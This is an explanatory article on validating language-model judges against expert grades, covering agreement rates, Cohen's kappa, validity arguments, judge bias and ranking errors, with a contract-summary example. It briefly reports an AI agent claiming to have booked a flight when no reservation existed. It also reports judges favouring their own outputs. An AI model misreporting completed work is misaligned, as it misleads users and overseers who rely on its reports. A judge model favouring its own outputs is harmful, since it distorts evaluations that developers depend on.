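# Can automated grading by language models stand in for real-world performance? What sampling and cross-checking can establish

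## From a judge's verdict to a claim about real work

Much of what AI systems produce is free text, such as answers to customers or summaries of documents. To find out how good a system is, someone has to grade that text. For a long time people did this grading, but since about 2023 developers and researchers have given a growing share of it to language models, the same kind of program that produces the text. A language model that grades an AI system's outputs is usually called a judge, though some authors write "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge".

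People trust a judge's grades mainly because, on a sample of items, the grades match those of human experts. Developers then use the grades to support larger claims, for instance that a system handles a whole class of tasks well, or that a new version should replace the old one. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the match on the sample.

### What goes in and what comes out

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes the operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the outputs it evaluates and R is the result. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) also list the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer among the inputs, and note that the result can include explanations and suggested improvements. A developer puts these inputs into a prompt, and the model generates text in reply. A further processing step often turns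 that text into a usable label or number, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes.

Judges usually take one of three forms. The simplest returns pass or fail. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), for example, each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's output, and returned True or False with an explanation. A vote among several judges determined the final verdict.

Other judges score against a written rubric that describes what each criterion requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge must reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

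In the remaining form, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. This doesn't show how good either output is, since the better of two summaries may still be too poor to use. It also requires a second output, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that some open-ended tasks don't have one available.

### Why developers use judges

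Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code works well when a program can check the answer. For a software repair, the developer can run the software's tests, and a model judge adds little about correctness. Most written work can't be checked this way. Two good summaries of the same contract may have almost no sentences in common, so a program that looks for matching strings will reject at least one of them. Experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive.

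Dev and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, compared five ways of building a judge that scores one output at a time, using five language models and four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that experts had graded. A plain prompt with a single rubric did better than the more elaborate designs. In several cases it was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. This does not show that the judge matches the experts who supplied the reference grades. Anthropic recommends judges for open-ended tasks but tells developers to calibrate them against human graders.

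Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed commonly cited work on judges and found four recurring assumptions, all of which they dispute to some degree: that judges can stand in for human graders, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. The first matters most for claims about quality, and researchers have mostly defended it by showing that judges' scores correlate with human ones.

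### An assistant that summarises contracts

In a hypothetical example, a company builds an assistant that drafts contract summaries for lawyers. The expert grade is the pass or fail that a qualified lawyer gives a summary after checking it against the contract. Experts would pass 70% of the summaries. The company cannot afford to have experts read them all, so it uses a language-model judge that also returns pass or fail.

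The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, here 0.90. Its specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 0.80. "Truly good" means that an expert would pass the output. This is a simplification, because experts disagree with one another. For 1,000 summaries, these rates give the following counts.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
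| Judge passes | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Judge fails | 70 | 240 | 310 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the left-hand column (630 out of 700, or 90%) and specificity from the column beside it (240 out of 300, or 80%). The judge's pass rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69, or 69%. The agreement rate, the share of items on which judge and expert give the same verdict, is (630 + 240) / 1,000, or 87%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this.

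The judge's 69% is one point below the experts' 70%, although the judge is wrong about 130 summaries in every 1,000. The 70 good summaries it fails happen to nearly offset the 60 bad ones it passes. With a different mix of good and bad summaries, the same judge would make these two kinds of error in different proportions, and they might not cancel out.

The company's customers care about the outcome, meaning what happens when somebody uses the output, and none of these figures measures that. In this example, the outcome is whether a lawyer relies on the summary without reworking it. Suppose the company now advertises that about seven in ten of its summaries are ready for a lawyer to use. Getting from the 69% to that claim requires several inferences.

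### The chain of inference

| Step | From | To | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge's verdict on an item | The expert grade on the same item | Judge and expert answer the same question, and the judge errs rarely or at rates that somebody has measured. |
| Generalization | The graded items | The task population, meaning all the tasks the claim is about | The graded items are a fair and sufficiently large sample of those tasks, and the developers did not tune the system on them. |
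| Extrapolation | The expert grade | The outcome | Outputs that experts pass succeed in use, and outputs that they fail do not, at least at known rates. |
| Decision | A difference in scores | A choice of what to do | The difference reflects a difference in outcomes that is worth the cost and side effects of acting on it. |

The names of the steps come from educational testing. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, use them to explain how an examiner gets from watching a trainee doctor in a simulator to a decision about that trainee. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, explain that the claim from one inference becomes the datum for the next. They add that the four steps are examples, not a checklist, so a different use of scores may need a different chain of inferences.

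Scoring can fail even with an excellent judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study in which several language models worked as a team. The study was meant to count falsehoods that the models asserted, but its judge flagged any contradictory statement, so the count included cases where a model had merely reported a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the problem when scored in the original way. The error was larger under some experimental conditions than others, so it biased the comparison between them instead of adding noise.

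A milder version of the problem is common. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers test judges on SummEval, a benchmark of human-graded summaries. The original graders rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had their judges rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or dropped the definition of "fluency". When such studies report how well a judge agrees with the human graders, they are partly comparing answers to different questions.

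Whether the result generalizes depends on which items the company graded. If it graded summaries of short confidentiality agreements and its customers send hundred-page leases, the 69% applies only to the confidentiality agreements.

The extrapolation from an expert's grade to real work is easy to overlook because the expert's approval seems final. Anthropic's guide gives two examples from flight booking. In the first, an AI agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. In the second, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a booking task as the test defined success because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though the result was better for the customer. A contract summary can go wrong in the same way as the first example. An expert may approve it on every point of law, but if it omits the clause numbers, the lawyer who receives it has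 to reread the contract anyway. The expert's grade is a surrogate here, a measure used in place of the outcome of interest.

An accurate measure can be a good basis for one decision and a bad basis for another. Cook and Hatala offer a medical example. The prostate-specific antigen test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. It often gives high readings in healthy men, which leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the patient's health. It remains useful for monitoring patients after diagnosis and treatment.

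### Validity belongs to the inference

Testing theorists have long argued that each use of a score needs its own defence. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed treating the interpretation of a score as an argument, with the score as a premise and a statement or decision as the conclusion. His example is an algebra test that sorts students into a calculus course or a remedial one. The argument assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra it requires, and that the cutoff is set correctly. It also rests on a usually unstated assumption that the remedial course works. If it doesn't, the placement system fails, however good the test is. Kane expected most flaws to lie in doubtful assumptions of this kind, since errors of logic are easier to find and fix.

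He also warned that testers without a clear argument tend to collect whatever evidence is convenient and, at worst, to treat one easy kind as a complete answer. An agreement rate can be evidence of this kind, since it takes a few hundred expert grades and an afternoon of arithmetic, while a study of what lawyers do with the summaries takes months.

Kane's later statement of the approach, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), holds that testers validate a proposed interpretation or use, not the test or its scores. More ambitious claims need more support. Support for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use, and rejecting a use does not necessarily mean rejecting the interpretation. The professional standards for testing in the United States similarly define validity in terms of both interpretations and proposed uses, a definition Shepard (2016) calls a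 consensus after a century of disagreement. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (2022) points out that evidence of validity therefore does not "travel" with a test. An exam that works well for deciding which medical students pass a paediatrics course needs new evidence before anyone uses it to license doctors.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this account to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Their procedure has four steps:

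1. State the intended inference, including its scope.
2. List the conditions under which it would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Reported error rates on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, which researchers took as progress in image classification generally. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same, and comparisons with other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim about error rates and keep a claim about which models are better. This narrower claim is enough to track progress in the field, but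 a buyer can't use it to work out how often a model will be wrong.

They also borrow Kane's image of the inferences as spans of a bridge. One failing span can invalidate the conclusion even if the others are sound, so a researcher does best to look for the weakest. Adding evidence to a span that already holds helps little. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) likewise warns that a validity argument fails when an early assumption lacks evidence.

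### Validity as a property of the test

A rival view treats validity as a property of the test itself. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, a judge would be valid if summaries really differ in quality and those differences cause its verdicts.

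Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges' verdicts stayed the same when an edit to a text left the relevant quality unchanged (steadiness) and shifted when a small edit changed that quality (sensitivity). Among judges that scored at least 0.90 on steadiness, the typical scores were 0.945 for steadiness and only 0.319 for sensitivity. A judge can therefore give consistent verdicts while responding weakly to the quality it is meant to measure.

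Such experiments test only the scoring step, however. A judge could pass them even if the company graded the wrong contracts. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary, since one concerns what a measurement is and the other concerns what people may conclude from it. The argument-based account is more helpful for claims about what happens in use, because it covers every step from the judge's verdict to the claim.

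Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, criticizes it for offering little help in working out what an abstract quality such as reasoning consists of, and for making validity very broad by including the consequences of using a score. The first objection matters most for claims about general abilities and less for claims about whether a lawyer reworked a summary, which anyone in the office can observe.

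Applying the four-step procedure to the advertisement shows the limits of its evidence. The intended inference is that about seven in ten summaries are ready for a lawyer to use, and the conditions are those in the table of steps. The company's evidence, an 87% agreement rate, bears only on scoring. It therefore supports a narrower claim, roughly that experts would pass about 70% of the summaries of contracts in the test set. To support the broader claim, the company would need a sample from its customers' actual contracts and a record of which summaries their lawyers had to redo.

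## What agreement between a judge and experts measures

The company's evidence for its judge is an agreement rate of 87%. That figure depends on the judge, but also on factors such as the mix of good and bad summaries in the sample, how often the lawyers agree with one another, and whether each summary has a single right grade.

### Agreement and chance

Two graders who never read the summaries would still agree on some of them. Suppose one passes a random 70% of summaries, matching the experts' pass rate, and the other passes a random 69%, matching the judge's. Both would pass the same summary 48.3% of the time (0.70 × 0.69) and both would fail it 9.3% of the time (0.30 × 0.31), so they would agree 57.6% of the time by chance.

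Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. For the contract judge, κ = (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose the company improves its assistant until experts pass 95% of the summaries. The judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 and its specificity of 0.80. In 1,000 summaries, the judge passes 855 of the 950 good ones and fails 40 of the 50 bad ones.

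| | Original assistant | Improved assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 70% | 95% |
| Judge passes | 69% | 86.5% |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 89.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 57.6% | 82.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Share of the judge's fails that experts also fail | 77% | 30% |

The agreement rate goes up and kappa drops by almost half, although the judge is the same. When nearly every summary is good, two graders agree most of the time by chance. Kappa counts only agreement beyond chance, and the judge's errors leave it with less than half of what was possible. A program that passed every summary unread would reach 95% agreement on the improved assistant, which is higher than the real judge's rate, but its kappa would be 0.

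*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls this the kappa paradox, which statisticians have discussed since at least 1990. The drop in kappa corresponds to a practical problem, though it can look like a defect in the metric. If the judge fails a summary by the original assistant, an expert would usually fail it too, but a summary it fails by the improved assistant is probably fine. A developer who uses the judge to find the improved assistant's bad summaries will therefore mostly find good ones.

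So no fixed value of kappa shows that a judge is good enough. Researchers often label ranges of kappa, and on one common scale 0.69 is "substantial" agreement and 0.39 is only "fair". Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge more directly because they don't depend on the mix of good and bad outputs. But they can still change if the outputs themselves change. For example, an improved assistant may make subtler mistakes, which the judge catches less often.

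### Five statistics that are one number

Validation studies often report several correlation coefficients alongside the agreement rate. If both graders give only pass or fail, five common ones are always equal: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that reporting several of them gives an illusion of corroborating evidence.

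The contract example shows why. Kendall's correlation compares pairs of summaries. A pair counts in the judge's favour if judge and expert both pass one summary and both fail the other, which happens in 630 × 240 = 151,200 pairs for the original assistant. A pair counts against the judge if the two graders put the summaries in opposite orders, which happens in 60 × 70 = 4,200 pairs. The difference is 147,000. Dividing it by a term that adjusts for the many ties, about 211,900, gives 0.69. The formula for phi contains the same products. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. With only two possible verdicts, ranking just relabels them, so the correlation doesn't change.

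Kappa has the same numerator as phi but a different denominator, so it also reflects any difference in pass rates. It equals phi when the judge and the experts pass the same share of outputs, and otherwise it is closer to zero. For the original assistant, the two are almost identical. For the improved assistant, phi is 0.45 and kappa is 0.39, because the judge passes 86.5% of the summaries and the experts pass 95%.

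None of this applies to scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, where the correlations can differ and may each be informative. It also doesn't apply if the judge may answer "cannot assess". A developer can drop those items, count them as fails or treat them as a third verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch show that each choice changes what is being measured. If the judge declines the hardest contracts and the developer drops them, the agreement rate describes only the easier ones.

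### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest comparison of this kind so far. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers. In each item the judge chose between two answers. The items came from three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, with human experts' preferences as the reference.
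- JudgeBench has 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, where the reference is which answer is correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer carries the label "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. On MT-Bench the gap was 34 to 41 percentage points. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can't account for all of it. They excluded items that experts had called ties when they computed raw agreement, but apparently included them for kappa. If the three verdicts were evenly spread, chance agreement would be about one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48.

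RewardBench allows a cleaner comparison, since its labels contain no ties and a coin flip would match them half the time. The gap between percent agreement and kappa there averaged about 10 points, ranged from 6 to 21, and was largest for the weakest judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, agreed with 83% of the labels but had a kappa of 0.62. On JudgeBench, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 66% of the labels but had a kappa of only 0.28.

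The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51 and neighbouring judges were often less than a point apart. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Judges that seem about equally good at predicting which answer people prefer can therefore differ widely in how well they recognise which answer is correct. A company that picks a judge for its agreement with people's chatbot preferences learns little about how well that judge checks a summary against a contract.

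Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges repeat their own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B did so almost perfectly on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is complete consistency, but it was also the judge most affected by the order of the answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen's choices were off by 19 percentage points, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a reliability of 0.988, were off by 12.5 points. High reliability therefore doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that always favors one position will repeat its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones.

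The high repeatability is partly due to the settings. Norman and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at zero and as little as 70% at a temperature of 1. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found judges inconsistent with themselves across a range of tasks. Norman and colleagues also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

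### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can always agree with all of them. Researchers therefore compare the agreement between judge and expert with the agreement between two experts. Many treat the agreement between experts as a ceiling and argue that a judge that comes close to it is about as good as another human grader.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI, tests AI systems on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a spreadsheet. Experts in each occupation compared the systems' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. To make grading cheaper, OpenAI built an experimental judge from its model GPT-5 to make the same comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks.

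The expert and the automated judge each graded an item 1 if they picked the AI system's work, 0 if they picked the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues defined agreement on an item as 1 − |H − A|, where H is the expert's grade and A is the automated one. If one picked a winner and the other called a tie, agreement was 0.5. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the judge and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

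Much of the experts' 71% agreement could arise by chance, so the five-point gap understates how far the judge falls short of them. Random grades would score about 56% if all three grades were equally common, and 50% if there were no ties and the other two were equally common. Above those baselines, the judge achieves only about two-thirds to three-quarters as much agreement as the experts do. The true share depends on the actual mix of grades. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues considered it a poor fit because their grades are ordered. Weighted kappa would have worked here because it gives partial credit for near misses.

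Agreement also varied between systems. The judge matched experts less well on outputs from OpenAI's own more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Agreement was highest for weak systems, both between the judge and experts and among experts, because weak work is easy to tell from a professional's. In the 2025 paper, the best system won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By the time of the team's *GDPval* conference poster (2026), the top system had reached about 74%, so developers now face a harder grading job than the one on which the judge's 66% agreement was measured.

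Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement calculation because the judge often couldn't grade them or was less likely to grade them reliably, for instance when checking the work required internet access or a programming language other than Python. They do not consider the judge a full substitute for experts and still recommend expert grading.

On simpler tasks, some judges have agreed with people more closely than people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 judges and three trained annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Han and colleagues call four judges "super-consistent" because they agreed with the annotators unusually well, but leave open whether this shows greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify. The distinction between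 these judges and human-like ones is shaky because it depends on how much agreement varied among three pairs of annotators. Han and colleagues classed one judge with a kappa of 0.804 as super-consistent and another with 0.806 as human-like.

A judge can exceed the agreement rate between experts by being more accurate than any one of them, so that rate is not a true ceiling. Suppose each summary has a right grade, and each lawyer independently finds it 90% of the time. Two lawyers would then agree 82% of the time, because both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each lawyer 90% of the time.

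The same arithmetic partly supports the argument from the ceiling. If the judge's errors are also unrelated to the lawyers', a judge that agrees with them 82% of the time must be right 90% of the time, as each lawyer is. But the errors may well be related. If the lawyers and the judge are all too easily impressed by confident prose, they will pass the same bad summaries, and each shared mistake will count as agreement.

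### Equal agreement, different errors

A judge that is right as often as a lawyer may still make different kinds of errors. The table below adds two judges to the contract example, one very strict and one very lenient. All three grade 1,000 summaries, of which experts pass 700.

| Judge | Good summaries it fails | Bad summaries it passes | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
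| Original | 70 | 60 | 87% | 0.69 | 69% |
| Strict | 130 | 0 | 87% | 0.72 | 57% |
| Lenient | 0 | 130 | 87% | 0.65 | 83% |

All three judges agree with experts equally often. Their kappas differ a little, but a kappa of 0.72 or 0.65 doesn't show which judge is strict and which is lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the agreement rate, kappa and the correlations all stay the same if the counts for the two kinds of error are swapped. They advise researchers to report the full table of counts, or at least enough to tell the two kinds of error apart.

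A strict judge makes the company redo good summaries, while a lenient one lets bad summaries reach customers. Human graders can be strict or lenient too, but a panel of several lawyers will often include some of each, so their leanings partly cancel. If the company uses one judge for everything, the same leaning affects every summary's grade and distorts the total score.

Adding the official solution to a judge's prompt can reverse the direction of its errors. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Without the official solution, there were 13 answers to which all five models gave full marks and the human markers gave zero, and 9 where the reverse happened. With the solution in the prompt, the counts changed to 2 and 12.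 The solution helped the models spot plausible wrong answers, but they still rejected correct ones in an unexpected form, such as 9.361 yards where the solution had 9.4.

The agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Missing a reversed liability cap lowers a judge's rate by the same amount as penalizing a heading the experts accepted.

### When the experts' grades are a weak reference

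Experts sometimes disagree too much for their grades to serve as the truth, as they have so far. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues collected not only short questions but also scripts of five short essays each, on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five experienced markers graded every script out of 100. Their marks differed by 6.84 points on average, and they hardly agreed on which scripts were better. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

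Without guidance, the language models marked much more harshly than the humans. The average of the five models' marks differed from the average human mark by 13.4 points. Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models a marking guide and example essays with their human marks, and the error fell to 3.16 points, less than half the typical difference between two human markers. But the correlation between the models' ranking of the scripts and the human ranking was only 0.034, so the models' marks gave almost no indication of which essays the humans ranked higher, even though the models would count as better markers than the experts by the usual reading of the human ceiling.

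The comparison favours the models. The 3.16 is their distance from the average of five markers, and averaging removes much of the individual markers' noise, whereas the 6.84 is the distance between two single markers. Human marks in the study had a standard deviation of about 6. Given that spread and almost no agreement between markers, a program that gave every script the average mark would miss the five-marker average by only about 2 points, less than the models' 3.16.

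The models' marks were much closer to the human marks where the human markers had something definite to agree on. For the physics questions, at least two of the three markers gave the same mark on 97% of items. The models' average mark had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human reference, or 0.89 when the models were given the official solution. For scientific plots, which have checkable features such as labelled axes, the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Older language models, not students, wrote the answers to the physics questions, and Yeadon and colleagues regard those results as an upper bound on performance with real students.

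A definite reference can still be wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues put deliberately false solutions in the prompt, the models' average error rose from 8% to 32% of the available marks. In five cases, all five models gave zero to an answer that humans had marked fully correct. If the company gave its judge a reference summary containing a mistake, the judge might well fail summaries that got that point right.

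Essay markers may disagree because they are careless or inconsistent, or because more than one grade is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items whose grading criteria allow several valid interpretations. A contract summary that omits a minor renewal clause may be adequate for one client but not for another. If a lawyer grading the summary can only choose pass or fail, the recorded grade won't show that the other was also defensible.

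An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains how this misleads developers. People and language models may settle ambiguous items differently, so the agreement rate partly measures whether they settle them the same way. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 summaries could reasonably pass or fail, and lawyers always fail them when forced to choose. Judge A passes all 100 and makes 60 real errors on the other 900. Judge B fails all 100, as the lawyers do, but makes 130 real errors on the rest. Judge A's agreement rate is 84% and Judge B's is 87%, so a company choosing by agreement rate would pick Judge B, which makes more than twice as many real errors.

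Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every grade they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, they found that judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with these fuller ratings. The problem should be smaller where criteria are precise, since fewer items will have more than one defensible grade.

### What agreement establishes when the reference is sound

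An agreement rate is good evidence about the scoring step when experts largely agree with one another, most items have one defensible grade, and the experts grade without seeing the judge's grades. The last condition is easy to meet. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded a subset of answers to BusinessCaseBench, a set of business-school case questions, before they saw any automated rubric or score.

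Under these conditions, an agreement rate limits how far the judge's pass rate on the graded items can be from the experts'. If the judge and experts disagree on 13% of the summaries, their pass rates can differ by at most 13 points. The strict and lenient judges above are the two extremes, passing 57% and 83% of the summaries when the experts pass 70%. With 98% agreement, the pass rates could differ by at most two points, which is close enough for many purposes even if nobody knows the direction of the errors. With 87% agreement, the company needs to know the direction, so it needs separate counts of the good summaries the judge failed and the bad ones it passed.

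The number of graded items limits the precision of those counts. If lawyers grade 300 randomly chosen summaries and the judge agrees on 87%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 90%. But only about 15 of 300 summaries by the improved assistant would be bad. If the judge caught 12 of them, its specificity, the share of bad summaries it detects, could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 93%.

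## How a judge with high agreement can misstate a score or a ranking

With estimates of its judge's sensitivity and specificity, the company can work out how far the judge's pass rate will be from the experts'. This gap, called judge bias, is the judge's average score for a system minus the average expert grade for that system. Judge bias depends on the quality of the system as well as on the judge. It can differ widely between two systems even if the judge agrees with experts equally often on both.

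### Deriving the bias

Let b be the share of outputs that experts would pass, p the judge's sensitivity and q its specificity. The bad outputs that the judge wrongly passes make up (1 − q)(1 − b) of the total and raise its score. The good outputs that it wrongly fails make up (1 − p)b and lower it. Therefore:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

For the contract judge, with p = 0.90 and q = 0.80, this comes to 0.20 − 0.30b.

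| Experts pass | Judge passes | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| 70% | 69% | −1 point |
| 90% | 83% | −7 points |

The bias is zero when experts would pass two-thirds of the summaries. The judge's score is too high when the true pass rate is below that level, because there are more bad summaries to pass by mistake, and too low when the rate is above it, because there are more good summaries to fail by mistake. The original assistant's score was nearly right only because its true pass rate happened to be close to two-thirds.

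The judge also shrinks the differences between systems. If a system's true pass rate rises 40 points, from 50% to 90%, the judge's pass rate rises by only 28. Each point of true improvement moves the judge's pass rate by p + q − 1 points, which is 0.70 here. As long as that number is positive and the same for every system, the judge will rank systems correctly, given enough graded items. A company that only wants to know which of two versions is better could then use the raw scores, though it would need a larger sample to detect the smaller difference.

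### A worse system with a higher score

A judge's error rates often differ between systems. Suppose the company compares its assistant, System A, with a rival, System B, that writes more polished summaries. The judge passes a larger share of B's good summaries than of A's, but it also passes a larger share of B's bad ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 70% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
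| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Judge passes | 69% | 72.9% |
| Judge bias | −1 point | +6.9 points |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 86.5% |

System A is four points better, but the judge scores System B 3.9 points higher. The judge's agreement rates for the two systems are almost identical, so comparing them wouldn't expose the error. Grading more summaries with the same judge makes the wrong ranking look more certain. With 1,000 summaries from each system, B's lead is just under two standard errors, so a careful analyst might still attribute it to chance. With 10,000 from each, the lead is about six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

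Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general result about such reversals. As with the strict and lenient judges earlier, a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a system's score by up to 1 − r. It could overrate one system and underrate another, so unless more is known about its errors, two systems are certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 87% agreement, that threshold is 26 points. Leading systems often differ by about two points, and guaranteeing their order would require more than 99% agreement on every system.

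This worst case occurs only if all the judge's errors on the better system are good outputs that it failed, and all its errors on the worse system are bad outputs that it passed. Real judges usually make both kinds of error on both systems, and equal biases don't affect the ranking. In the example the two biases are 7.9 points apart, far less than 26. A high agreement rate therefore can't rule out a wrong ranking, but this doesn't mean that rankings will usually be wrong.

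Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by checking whether a system's answer matches its own, and the judge is right on 80 of them. System X is right on those 80 and 5 others, and System Y is right on the same 80 and 15 others. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a system scores a point only by being wrong too. X therefore scores 95 and Y scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

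A full reversal requires systems that are right wherever the judge is right, which real systems only approximate. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, a model with 79% accuracy, to grade ten leading models of mid-2024 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Those models are old now, but the problem arises whenever a system is better than its judge. If the contract judge misreads a notice period, for example, it will fail the summaries that state the period correctly. Dorner and colleagues also find that when a system is better than its judge, there is a limit on how many expert grades the judge can save.

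### Self-preference

Error rates differ between systems partly because of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from itself or related models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher scores it gives them.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline,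 which was how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The more capable judges were no fairer. Of the thirteen models that could pick out a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six substantially favoured themselves, four substantially favoured others and three were close to neutral.

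The definition of equal quality is the weak point because it depends on the two scoring models. When three human experts sorted answers into groups of similar quality, their groupings matched the models' classification on about 80% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a correct response to real differences in quality. The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's preference for a style that its own answers share. That matters for explaining self-preference, but a preference for style distorts a score just as much.

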